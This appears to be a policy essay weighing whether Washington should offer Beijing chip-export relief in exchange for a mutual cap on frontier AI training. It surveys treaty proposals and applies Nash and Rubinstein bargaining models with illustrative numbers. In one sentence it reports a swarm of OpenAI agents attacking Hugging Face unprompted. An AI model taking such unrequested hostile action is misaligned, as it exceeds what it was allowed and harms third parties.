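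Inspectors would enforce the limits by monitoring chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips, which are about as fast at arithmetic as H200s, cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of their peak speed, they would take five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a developer could hardly break the training limit with one unmonitored cluster. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips, and the treaty's members would track new ones as manufacturers produced them.

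Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third each year. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would have needed 27 times as many at the start. Governments would interview researchers and run whistleblower programmes to detect violations. This would be intrusive, but Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

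Under the proposed treaty, the US and China would accept the same limits, and each would have a veto on the governing council. Scher and colleagues expect the two governments to join out of fear once their leaders understand the danger, though they admit that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025. The incentives they mention for joining are for other countries, which would gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and could face sanctions.

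The treaty would still benefit China because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, the United States would give up its lead. If Chinese leaders expected to stay behind in an open race, they might consider that a sufficient concession.

The campaign group Pause AI also assumes that China would want a treaty. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes its view that a pause should appeal to Beijing if other countries have to stop too and enforcement is good enough. Its appeal depends on what Beijing fears. A Chinese leader who thought superintelligence was decades away would probably want more than protection from it in return for letting foreign inspectors into the country's data centres.

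Chip relief would be less risky for Washington once such inspections were running. At present, any H200 it licenses might help to train a frontier model. If inspectors could monitor how every large group of chips was used, Chinese companies could use extra chips to run existing models in factories and hospitals but would struggle to train a banned model unnoticed. The extra chips would still be dangerous if the treaty collapsed, because China could resume training sooner. Washington would therefore prefer to deliver them after the inspections began, while Beijing might want them before it let the inspectors in.

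### Keeping the controls while seeking an agreement

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants to slow AI development but not halt it. His reasons, given in September, were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. The first is also a problem for the MIRI draft, which concentrates on training. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could do much of AI development, governments would have to control how companies run existing models too.

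Amodei proposed three steps, though not necessarily in this order. AI companies would give outside evaluators about the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei thought that global pacing would require cooperation with China, but he also wanted to keep the restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported that he called for a lead "as large as possible" and for action against chip smuggling and unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of another company's model). In November, he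 restated the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

Amodei's plan would keep the export controls in place rather than offer relief, the most obvious concession, in exchange for restraint. Domestic rules would slow American laboratories, the controls would slow Chinese ones, and an agreement might follow. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that under his proposed law, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones, and regulators could block models that were too capable for their safeguards. These rules differ from a training cap, and he prefers them to limits on compute.

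Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* explains the case for tight controls: the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. Rhodium Group estimated that strict enforcement, including an end to H200 licences, would raise the American compute advantage over Chinese firms in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. It also modelled a more transactional policy, under which Chinese companies could rent chips through large American cloud providers. By 2030, the results depend heavily on how many chips China can make itself.

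| US compute as a multiple of Chinese firms' compute, 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |
| Transactional policy | 5 | 3 |

If Chinese production grows slowly, the choice of policy makes an enormous difference, and Beijing would have reason to bargain for relief. If it grows quickly, strict controls lose much of their effect by 2030, and Washington would do better to trade them early. Beijing probably knows more about its factories than Washington does, so its willingness to wait would be some evidence that they are doing well.

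Tight controls give Beijing a reason to agree to restraint only if agreeing would loosen them. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, proposes a policy closer to this kind of pressure. It argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. In return for agreeing, China would avoid the threatened trade restrictions. Such a deal is hard to reconcile with Amodei's wish for the largest possible lead.

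The threat could also bring retaliation. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that Beijing could restrict rare earths and that the American AI boom relied on many data-centre components from China.

Amodei also has a commercial interest in his position, because his company competes with Chinese developers. In May, Anthropic credited export controls with helping democracies keep their lead in compute. That commercial interest makes his argument easier for Beijing to dismiss, though it does not make the argument wrong. China's foreign ministry dismissed it two days after the September essay.

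The United States may not need China's agreement for a modest slowdown. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated that Chinese developers, now six or seven months behind, would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American laboratories have already tested. If those laboratories held back each new model for another six months, Chinese developers would have to wait longer to learn from it, and the United States might keep its lead.

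That is a good argument against making concessions for a short delay, but the United States needs China's cooperation more for a longer or stricter halt. Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even if the United States kept its lead, a Chinese laboratory could still eventually build a dangerous system.

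### Easing the controls first

Some people who want a mutual pause would relax the chip controls before any agreement. They think competition between the two countries is the main obstacle to a pause, and that hostile measures against China's AI industry make Chinese leaders more suspicious and less willing to cooperate. The United States would allow more chip sales, or at least stop adding restrictions, and hope for Chinese restraint later without requiring anything from China in the meantime.

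They also argue that export controls, if they work, make an equal limit harder for Washington to accept, because a larger American lead gives the United States more to lose. China is unlikely to accept a lower limit than its rival, so on this view a deal becomes easier as the two countries draw level. The Cold War offers some support, since Washington and Moscow first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up.

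A smaller gap could also make both countries race harder, because either could lose its position by slowing down for a few months. The chips might then increase the danger before any agreement reduced it. And a government that has received relief without giving anything in return may reasonably expect more.

The H200 decision is the closest thing to a trial of this approach. Beijing announced no AI commitment in return, but it was a poor trial because Beijing did not much want the chips. A better trial would offer something that Beijing wants and Washington can take back, such as a temporary suspension of the November rule on rented capacity.

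The proposals so far differ in who moves first and in what China would get.

| Proposal | China's part | Washington's part | Order | Payment to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Regulate frontier AI | Regulate its own; supply chips to members | Rules first, then chips for as long as China complies | Named: chips, possibly other benefits |
| Scher and colleagues | Halt large training runs and admit inspectors | The same | Together, in stages | None named; they rely on shared fear |
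| Amodei | Coordinate on safety and pace | Slow its own laboratories; keep chip controls | American rules can come first | None named |
| Salib | Join a mutual slowdown | Join too; drop the threat to trade | Threat first | Named: escape from a penalty |
| Easing first | A pause, later | Relax chip controls | Washington first | Chips, without a condition |

### The case for separate talks

Scott Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, rejects any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Singer, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment, also thinks a grand bargain to relax AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. He proposes that the two governments compare ways of testing models for extreme risks, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They would not share their methods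 for extracting sensitive data from models, or specialised knowledge of fields such as biology.

He thinks such talks can work better than the Geneva ones because Chinese researchers have since begun to test for extreme risks themselves. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that results from Shanghai AI Lab resembled his own company's. The Korea Times reported that Concordia AI found the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. If Beijing wants to manage these risks for its own reasons, Washington need not offer concessions to get it to discuss them. But a growing research field is weak evidence that China's leaders would limit training.

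A chips-for-safety deal would also trade something definite for a promise that is hard to check. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes the science of verification as immature and recommends investing in it. If that investment succeeds, this objection will weaken.

Singer also expects that Beijing's opposition to slowing down may soften as Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Washington might then be making concessions for something Beijing would later do anyway. But if AI development is speeding up, as Amodei believes, waiting is risky because Beijing could change its mind too late.

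MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, oppose negotiating at all and favour what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action. Technical experts from both governments would share what they had learned, and each government would adopt the measures it found sensible without making them conditional on what the other did. MacCarthy and Schonander reject offering China better chips in return for limits on its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. They also consider Paul Triolo's suggestion of agreeing on red lines for dangers such as AI-enabled cyberattacks too ambitious for now.

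They offer the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a model because the two sides already agreed on the substance and had to negotiate only when and where to state it.

Parallel action suits measures a country would take alone. A government that tests its own models learns something useful even if its rival tests none. Parallel action suits a training cap less well, because each country loses more by holding back if the other does not. MacCarthy and Schonander refuse to make one side's restraint depend on the other's, which rules out a mutual cap as well as concessions in exchange for one. They would accept this, since they do not want an arms-control treaty. Their argument is a good reason to keep chips out of talks on testing, but it does not show how the two countries could agree on a cap.

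Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would keep export controls out of AI talks with China. He would tighten the controls to keep the largest possible U.S. lead, and he thinks China could still cooperate on safety. He hopes the talks will produce agreements that constrain China's AI development and impose "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities" (quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander).

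McGuire's plan offers Beijing only American restraint in return for limiting its own AI. Beijing would also lose access to chips, and the limits on the United States, which is already ahead, would be modest. Beijing might agree if it were frightened enough of its own systems or of an unrestrained United States. Otherwise it would probably ask for relief from the export controls, whether or not they were on the agenda.

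The Cold War is the best precedent for McGuire's position. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements while competing to sell nuclear power technology and gain a strategic advantage. Western countries also kept their export controls on the Soviet bloc throughout that period. But the Soviet Union could build its missiles without Western supplies, so the controls did not determine its strength under a treaty. Chip controls affect how much AI China can develop, which is also what a training cap would limit, so Chinese negotiators could hardly judge a cap without considering how many chips China would have.

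### Suspicion and trade disputes

Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, argues in The Korea Times that tariff truces and chip access should not be exchanged for promises about risks that cross borders. She wants talks in which each side learns what the other fears and is doing about it, and she wants them protected from economic disputes. Her worry is reasonable, because a quarrel over soybeans or magnets could end a training cap that depended on the trade truce.

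But Washington cannot keep the subjects apart by itself, as it found in Geneva. Separation worked better in November 2026, when Trump and Xi discussed AI despite the new rule on rented chips, though they did not agree on any limit on training.

Thorbecke also reports Chinese fears that AI safety is another name for containment. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV has warned that the talks could become an attempt to hold back China's technology. Because MacCarthy and Schonander take this fear seriously, they would not use safety talks to press China on open-source models.

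The same fear can also be a reason to link the two. If Washington asks for a training cap while it tightens the chip controls, Beijing will see both as ways of holding China back. An offer to relax the controls would be evidence that the cap had a different purpose. But the offer would create problems for Washington, which has defended the controls as a matter of national security. Dutch and Japanese officials might ask why they should maintain their own controls if the United States was willing to bargain away its own.

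Even with separate talks, the two governments could still trade export-control relief for AI limits, because MacCarthy and Schonander would allow further talks on export controls elsewhere and the same leaders would oversee both. Experts could agree on tests or inspections without mentioning chips, while Trump and Xi decided whether to ease the controls. This would protect the technical work from some trade disputes, but Beijing could still withhold its consent to a cap until it got the chips or equipment it wanted.

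## Working out which side can demand payment

Withholding consent to a training cap works only against a government that wants the cap more. Many therefore claim that the less concerned side has the leverage, because it loses less if talks fail and the other side must offer concessions to get its agreement.

The claim assumes that the more concerned side wants a mutual limit and that the less concerned side has something to give up. A simple bargaining model gives a rough estimate of how large the concession would be when both assumptions hold, and shows what happens when one fails.

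### A bargaining model

The standard model of bargaining comes from the mathematician John Nash. *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) describes how two people would divide gains that neither could get without an agreement. The baseline is the no-deal outcome, which counts as zero for both.

Let a and b be the net gains to sides A and B from a mutual limit, before any payment. Each side's net gain includes effects such as the dangers it would avoid, the rival's progress it would no longer have to fear and the progress its own laboratories would give up. A side with a positive net gain would accept the limit without payment, while a side with a net loss would refuse unless the other's payment at least covered that loss.

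Suppose a limit is worth a to A and b to B. If A pays B an amount t, A ends up with a − t and B with b + t. Both results must be above zero, or one side will prefer no deal. The payment only moves value from A to B, so the total is always a + b. A deal is therefore possible only if a + b is above zero. If the limit harms one side more than it benefits the other, no payment can make both better off.

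When a + b is positive, many payments would leave both sides better off, and they still have to settle on one. Nash listed conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. The two sides should not accept one outcome if another is better for both. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. If they would choose an outcome from a list, they should still choose it when some of the other outcomes are removed. The settlement should not depend on the units each side uses to measure its gains. Nash proved that the only rule meeting all these conditions is to choose the outcome that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible.

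In this case the product is (a − t)(b + t). Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so a − t = b + t, which gives

t = (a − b) / 2

Each side then gains (a + b)/2 compared with no deal. A pays if a is larger than b, and B pays (t is negative) if b is larger. The payment always goes to the side that gains less from the limit itself, which matches the common claim.

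There is also a less formal reason to expect a roughly equal split. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, points out that whoever has the bigger share loses more if talks break down, and so has less reason to be tough. If Beijing were about to receive nearly all the gains, it would risk a lot by asking for more, while Washington would lose little by refusing.

Nash assumed that the two bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. None of these assumptions fits Washington and Beijing well. Each has to guess what terms the other would accept, and a government that wants a limit can demand more for agreeing to it by pretending not to care about it.

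The formula also assumes that A loses exactly as much from a payment as B gains. That is roughly true of money but not of chips. In Nash's own example of barter, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale of value and Jack gains 5 on his. The product rule still picks out that trade, but the gains need not be equal. Washington and Beijing would mostly barter too, so (a − b)/2 is a better guide to who pays, and to what raises or lowers the price, than to the amount.

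Experiments give the model limited support. The theory behind *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict* predicts that when offers are binding, the person making the offer will keep most of the gain and the other will accept. In the laboratory, binding offers reduced conflict and split the gain more equally than predicted, but 30% of recipients rejected them. If governments behave at all similarly, an offer that would leave both sides better off could still fail.

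### Three illustrative cases

The numbers below are invented. They could stand for billions of dollars or any other unit in which both sides can value a concession.

| A's gain from the limit (a) | B's gain from the limit (b) | Combined gain | Payment from A to B | Each side's gain after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | 9 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 14 | 3 | 7 |
| −2 | −1 | −3 | none | no deal |

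In the top row, A fears advanced AI and B would slightly prefer to carry on. B needs at least 1 to accept and A would give up to 10, so an equal split of the gains sets the payment at 5.5, halfway between the two. Of that, 1 compensates B for its loss, and B gets the other 4.5 because A needs its consent.

When b rises to 4, B would be better off with the limit even if A paid nothing. In the model, B still receives a payment of 3, since A gains more and B can threaten to refuse. But the threat is weaker than before, because B would lose 4 by carrying it out. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, called this kind of dispute pure bargaining: each side would accept less rather than have no agreement, and each knows this about the other. He thought that logic alone could not settle such a dispute and that the result would depend on tactics, above all on which side could first bind itself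 to a position. An American president who needs Congress to approve chip sales might get good terms here, if Beijing believes that Congress will not change its position.

The sign of b therefore matters more to a designer than its exact size. If b is negative, a free deal is impossible and A has to find a payment. If b is positive, A can reasonably offer nothing at first and see whether B signs.

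The common claim does not account for the bottom row, where A is convinced that AGI is coming and fears it, but also prizes getting there first. Suppose A values the dangers it would avoid at 12. If A loses only 2 by holding back its own laboratories, its net gain is 10, as in the other rows. If it values winning the race at 14, its net gain is −2. B is less concerned than A, in that it expects less from AI, but it has no leverage because A does not want to buy what B could sell. Applied mechanically, the formula gives a payment of 0.5 from B to A, which would leave both with −1.5.

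This combination of fear and ambition is common in the American debate. Anthropic warns about losing control of AI, but the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* quotes its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, as saying in September 2026, "You cannot do safety from second place." A government that agreed with her might still want a limit, but only one that preserved its lead.

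### Restraint that costs nothing

A state that would not have built frontier systems anyway can demand little for agreeing not to build them. In the earlier case where A gains 10 and B loses 1, A's 10 might consist of 8 from B's restraint and 2 from slowing its own laboratories. If B was never going to train such models, A already has the 8 without a deal, and it can get the other 2 by slowing down alone because it has no rival to worry about. An agreement would then add nothing for A, so A should offer no concessions for it, except perhaps a small one for assurance that B will not change its mind.

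B can therefore demand large concessions only if it is relaxed about AI and also likely to build it. It is hard to meet both conditions. A government that dismisses superintelligence as a fantasy is telling the other side that it has no plans to build any. If it spends heavily on frontier training, it probably expects a lot from the technology.

It is unclear whether Beijing wants frontier AI models or only useful applications. China publicly emphasizes industrial uses, but the Los Angeles Times reports that American officials have found China-linked groups trying to steal or replicate the most advanced American models. If Beijing wants only useful applications, it would give up little by accepting a cap far above what those applications need, and Washington should offer little in return. If Beijing wants frontier models as well, its restraint is worth more, but Washington would also have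 more reason to doubt that it would comply.

### Who else is asking for something

Chinese manufacturers and hospitals need computing capacity whether or not their government thinks about AGI. Beijing may therefore care a great deal about getting chips even if it worries little about AI. A request for chips for ordinary industry is still a request for a concession, so Washington can ask for something in return, such as a training cap.

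Each side's bargaining power depends on how badly the other wants what it has. If China could buy all the chips it needed from Huawei, relief from American export controls would be worth little to it, and Washington would have to offer something else. If Chinese companies were desperately short of chips, Beijing might accept a cap on advanced AI in exchange for a modest number of export licences. Impatience over AI safety weakens Washington's position, but Beijing's impatience for chips can offset this.

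### The effect of the controls

Leverage also depends on what each side expects without a deal, and export controls change those expectations. Suppose that without controls, a mutual limit would be worth 10 to the United States (a = 10) and −1 to China (b = −1). Controls slow China down, so it expects to do worse in an open race and a mutual limit becomes more attractive to it. That might raise b to 2. The United States expects to do better in the race and gains less from stopping it, which might lower a to 7. The combined gain is still 9, but the US payment to China drops from 5.5 to 2.5.

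Very effective controls could reverse the direction of payment. If a fell to −1 and b rose to 5, Beijing would have to pay Washington 3 to share the gains equally. Tighter controls therefore reduce what Washington must pay for restraint, but if they made the American lead valuable enough, the combined gain could fall below zero and no deal would be possible.

The same arithmetic is a reason not to relax the controls unconditionally. If the United States lifted them first, the numbers would return to 10 and −1, the payment needed for a limit would rise from 2.5 to 5.5, and Washington would have already given away the obvious concession to offer. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied bargaining over resources that strengthen whoever gets them for the next round. That description fits advanced chips much better than soybeans.

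Threats of new restrictions also affect the payment by making the no-deal outcome worse. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his model to situations in which each side can threaten the other. Suppose Washington threatens a measure that would harm China by 4 and the United States by 1 if talks failed. Compared with that worse outcome, the limit is worth 11 to the United States and 3 to China, so the payment falls from 5.5 to 4. In general, the payment changes by half the difference between the two harms. If Beijing instead threatened to cut off rare earths, harming the United States by 5 and itself by 1, the payment would rise from 5.5 to 7.5.

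These results assume that the other side believes the threat. Schelling pointed out that someone who threatens mutual harm usually has no reason to carry it out once the threat has failed, so he must find a way to commit himself beforehand. Controls already in force avoid this problem because Washington can keep them by doing nothing, whereas carrying out a threat to halt trade would hurt its own companies when it had least to gain.

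The status quo also helps Beijing. Schelling asked whether a side that prefers the status quo can keep it simply by being unavailable to negotiate. No agreement currently limits frontier training, so either government can keep it unlimited by declining to talk. That would preserve both American export controls and China's freedom to train, and the side that dislikes this combination more will have to make the first offer.

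### Impatience

Nash's model leaves out time. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) adds it by having two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. A player who rejects a proposal makes the next one a round later. Each player values a delayed share less than an immediate one. For example, a player with a discount factor of 0.9 values one unit in the next round at 0.9 units now.

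Call the players' discount factors d₁ and d₂, and let x be the share that player 1 keeps when proposing. Player 2 could refuse and propose a division in the next round. In that round, player 2 would have to leave player 1 as much as player 1 could get by waiting again, which is d₁x, and would keep 1 − d₁x. Seen from the present round, that is worth d₂(1 − d₁x) to player 2. Player 1 need offer no more than this, so

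x = 1 − d₂(1 − d₁x), which gives x = (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂)

If both discount factors are 0.95, player 1 keeps about 51%, close to Nash's equal split. The small advantage comes from making the first offer. If player 1's factor is 0.9 and player 2's stays at 0.95, player 1's share falls to about 34%.

In the case where A gains 10 and B loses 1, for a combined gain of 9, this means that A keeps about 4.6 and pays about 5.4 if the two sides are equally patient. If A is slightly less patient than B, it keeps about 3.1 and pays about 6.9, over a quarter more.

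The exact figures depend on what form the losses from delay take. Rubinstein also considered players who lose a fixed amount each round instead of a fraction of the prize. Then a player who loses even slightly less per round than the other, and who proposes first, gets the entire prize. No negotiator could estimate these losses closely enough to use the result as a forecast, but it is a good reason not to appear hurried.

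Fear of AI can therefore weaken a government's bargaining position in two ways. A state that expects dangerous systems within a year or two values a limit highly, which raises the payment it makes in Nash's model, and it loses more with every month of talks. It might reasonably make large concessions anyway, since an agreement on better terms would be useless if it came after the dangerous systems.

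A government may also be impatient because delay favours the other side. Delay favours Beijing if Chinese chip factories are improving quickly, because relief from American export controls becomes less valuable to it. It favours Washington if AI systems are speeding up AI research and American laboratories have more of them, because the American lead could grow every month. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times that China seemed more willing to discuss an agreement as it appeared to fall behind. That fits the idea that a government is keener on a limit when it expects to do badly without a deal, though China's growing worry about AI may also explain the change.

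### Why payment usually means linkage

Any compensation the United States gave China for a cap would probably be a concession on another subject, because cash would look like tribute in Washington and like a bribe in Beijing. The two governments would therefore need to discuss more than the cap and a sum of money. Schelling observed that when two negotiations depend on each other, each can supply compensation for the other. Negotiators lose that source of compensation if they keep the two apart.

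Suppose again that a limit is worth 10 to Washington and −1 to Beijing. Beijing would refuse the limit by itself. Suppose also that easing chip controls is worth −2 to Washington and 4 to Beijing, so Washington would refuse that by itself. A deal that combines the two is worth 8 to Washington and 3 to Beijing, which gives both a reason to sign.

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, described this use of linkage as a form of exchange. They contrasted it with most of the well-known proposals of their time, in which a country dominant in one area used its power there to seek concessions in another. The United States could use its chip controls in either way.

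Linkage can even help the more concerned side. Schelling imagined two projects, each of which costs 3 and is worth 2 to A and 4 to B. If the projects are treated separately, A will not carry out either one, so B, the more concerned side, has to pay for both and gains 2 overall. But B can offer to do one if A does the other, and threaten to abandon both if A refuses. A would then pay 3 for benefits of 4 and should agree, which raises B's gain to 5.

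Washington could try something similar if it cared more than Beijing about both an emergency channel and joint work on testing models. It could refuse to contribute to either unless Beijing contributed too. The tactic depends on Beijing believing that Washington would give up two things it wants, which becomes harder to believe the more frightened Washington looks.

Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, found that adding issues to a negotiation may create room for a deal or give one side an advantage at the other's expense, but it may also destroy a deal that was available. Suppose a limit on advanced AI is worth 6 to Washington and 2 to Beijing, so both would sign it as it stands. If Washington insists on adding an end to Chinese chip subsidies, worth 1 to Washington and −10 to Beijing, the combined gain falls from 8 to −1, and no payment between them could make the package acceptable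 to both.

Negotiating more subjects together also takes more work. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that Tollison and Willett, as well as Sebenius, stressed the higher transaction costs of linked talks. A deal on chips and training would need export officials, trade negotiators, intelligence agencies and AI engineers to agree on a single text. The gain from linkage has to be large enough to justify the extra work, as it might be for a cap that Beijing would otherwise refuse.

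### Threats made in order to be paid

Paying someone to stop a harmful activity gives them a reason to start it, or at least to threaten to. The clearest example is a scheme to destroy HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The carbon-trading rules of the time treated a tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, refrigerant factories in developing countries, mainly China and India, could earn carbon credits by burning the waste gas HFC-23 instead of releasing it. Companies in rich countries bought the credits to meet their emissions targets. Because burning the gas was cheap and each tonne earned thousands of credits, factories could make more from destroying it than from selling the refrigerant. Michael Wara, a Stanford researcher, estimated in 2007 that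 the credits would cost buyers about €4.7 billion, while paying directly for the destruction would have cost about €100 million.

The scheme's designers had foreseen some of the danger, so they admitted only factories already operating and limited how much waste gas each could claim for. But Lambert Schneider, who studied the factories' records in 2011, found that they had produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits, apparently because they adjusted their output to the payment. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013. Before the ban took effect, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, publicised a Chinese official's warning that factories would stop burning the gas if nobody bought their credits.

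In the model's terms, the payment had changed the no-deal outcome. Buyers meant to pay for cuts below what the factories would have released anyway, but the factories could influence that amount. Governments later moved from payment to an obligation under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which requires members to destroy the gas as far as practicable.

A government seeking concessions for AI restraint could do something similar. It might announce a huge training project in order to offer to cancel it, or fund a state laboratory for automated research it did not otherwise want. Other countries might notice and begin their own projects. The same problem arises on the American side when restrictions are imposed in order to be traded away. Washington and Beijing have both entered trade talks with controls that were only weeks old.

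The comparison is imperfect because a factory could produce more waste gas cheaply, whereas a frontier training run is expensive and a laboratory would usually want the resulting model for its own sake. Beijing is therefore unlikely to build a frontier programme only to trade it away. But announcing one costs very little, and an undecided government might go ahead with building one if it expected concessions for stopping.

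Some precautions follow from the HFC-23 case. Negotiators could measure restraint against what each country was doing before the talks began, so that projects announced later would earn no concessions. They could match concessions to roughly what the other side loses by accepting a limit, not to what the limit is worth to the side making them, since the large profit per tonne made the waste gas attractive to produce. They could also refuse to increase the concessions at each renewal. The second precaution would be the hardest, because a government with bargaining power will want a share of the gain as well as compensation for its loss.

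Schelling suggested the simpler defence of refusing to discuss the subject. A latent threat of this kind becomes useful only when someone can attach it to an ordinary negotiation. If American trade negotiators had no authority to discuss AI training, Beijing could not demand concessions from them in return for stopping it. This is a good reason to keep AI safety and trade apart, but doing so would also prevent Washington from compensating Beijing for a limit that China had honest reasons to dislike.

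### Which side is less concerned in late 2026

In 2024, Chinese delegates in Geneva dismissed runaway AI as an academic concern, so anyone designing an exchange then would naturally have assumed that Washington would have to offer the concessions.

By September 2026, the public positions had almost reversed. China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control, and an American official told the Los Angeles Times that the article accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi's government. Chan said that Xi had mentioned the risk of losing control of technology in a prominent July speech, and that the subject was coming up more often in official speeches and documents. The week the spy chief's article appeared, Trump called the growing concern about AI a "hoax" and wrote that whoever wins AI wins.

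When Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September, Xi said their countries should keep the development of AI under human control, but Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported. The newspaper took the post as a sign that Trump would stand by his opposition to guardrails.

The Chinese evidence shows growing worry about AI, but it does not show that Beijing wants a mutual cap. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security told the Los Angeles Times that it would be a huge leap to conclude that Beijing saw uncontrollable AI as a problem that required negotiation, particularly while it felt at a disadvantage. Beijing could respond to the spy chief's fears by tightening control over its own companies. Its statements also help it diplomatically by letting Chinese officials present the United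 States as the source of the danger. The spy chief's article is still better evidence than most, since a security chief has little reason to tell the Party that its rule is at risk merely to embarrass Washington.

American policy is also less uniform than Trump's posts. Over the summer, his administration came to support a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced models. In September, it agreed with Beijing to a dialogue that was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the APEC summit later that month, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but added that "we have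 to be careful" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

All of this is compatible with a government that wants to avoid accidents and still win. Trump's stated views put the United States close to the case in which a is negative. Doubts about verification lower the number further. Top American officials question whether anyone could enforce an agreement with China, and if they expected Beijing to cheat half the time, they would count only half the benefit of Chinese restraint. So a low American number does not prove that officials are unafraid of AI.

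How much China would value a cap is harder to guess, but the figure has probably risen since 2024. China is behind, it faces tighter limits on rented chips, and its leaders talk more about losing control of AI. A cap that stopped both countries would relieve some of that pressure. But China would give up its chance of catching up at the frontier, and it might have to admit foreign inspectors.

If a is −2 and b is 5, the combined gain is 3 and the model gives a payment of 3.5 from China to the United States. China would compensate the United States for slowing down, perhaps with secure supplies of rare earths or large purchases of American goods. If b is only 1, no deal is possible. On the public evidence, either case describes late 2026 better than the familiar picture of a worried United States offering concessions to a relaxed China in return for restraint.

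Many of the Americans who want an agreement would trade some chip controls for a cap on advanced AI. Researchers who fear superintelligence would do so gladly, and some members of Congress might too. VOA reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But these people do not control export licences. Until the officials who control them want a cap for its own sake, Beijing has no one in Washington able and willing to offer concessions in return for its restraint. A serious accident could quickly change minds in Washington and increase the concessions Beijing could demand.

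## Choosing what to pay with

If a serious accident did persuade Washington to make concessions in exchange for a mutual limit, it would have to choose which ones to offer. A chip licence, a tariff cut and a statement about Taiwan might each win Beijing's consent, but Washington would sacrifice far more with some than with others. The best concession would be one that Beijing values highly and Washington can easily give up.

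### Cost and value

The bargaining example in which a mutual limit is worth 10 to the United States (a = 10) and −1 to China (b = −1) assumed that Beijing gained exactly what Washington gave up. Suppose instead that each unit of payment costs Washington c and is worth v to Beijing. Beijing needs value of at least 1 to cover its loss, so it needs 1/v units, which cost Washington c/v. Washington will not spend more than 10, so a deal requires

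c/v ≤ 10

Washington could therefore lose almost ten times as much from a concession as Beijing gained from it, and the deal could still leave both better off. The maximum ratio of loss to gain shrinks quickly if China dislikes the limit more. If b were −5, the ratio could not exceed 2.

The ratio also affects how the two sides share the gain. Call it r, and let s be the total that Washington spends. Washington keeps 10 − s, and Beijing gains s/r − 1. Nash's rule picks the s that makes the product of these gains largest, which is the same s that maximises (10 − s)(s − r). Those two factors have a fixed sum, so their product is largest when they are equal:

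s = (10 + r) / 2

| Cost to Washington per unit of value to Beijing (r) | Washington spends | Washington's net gain | Beijing's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.25 | 4.75 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

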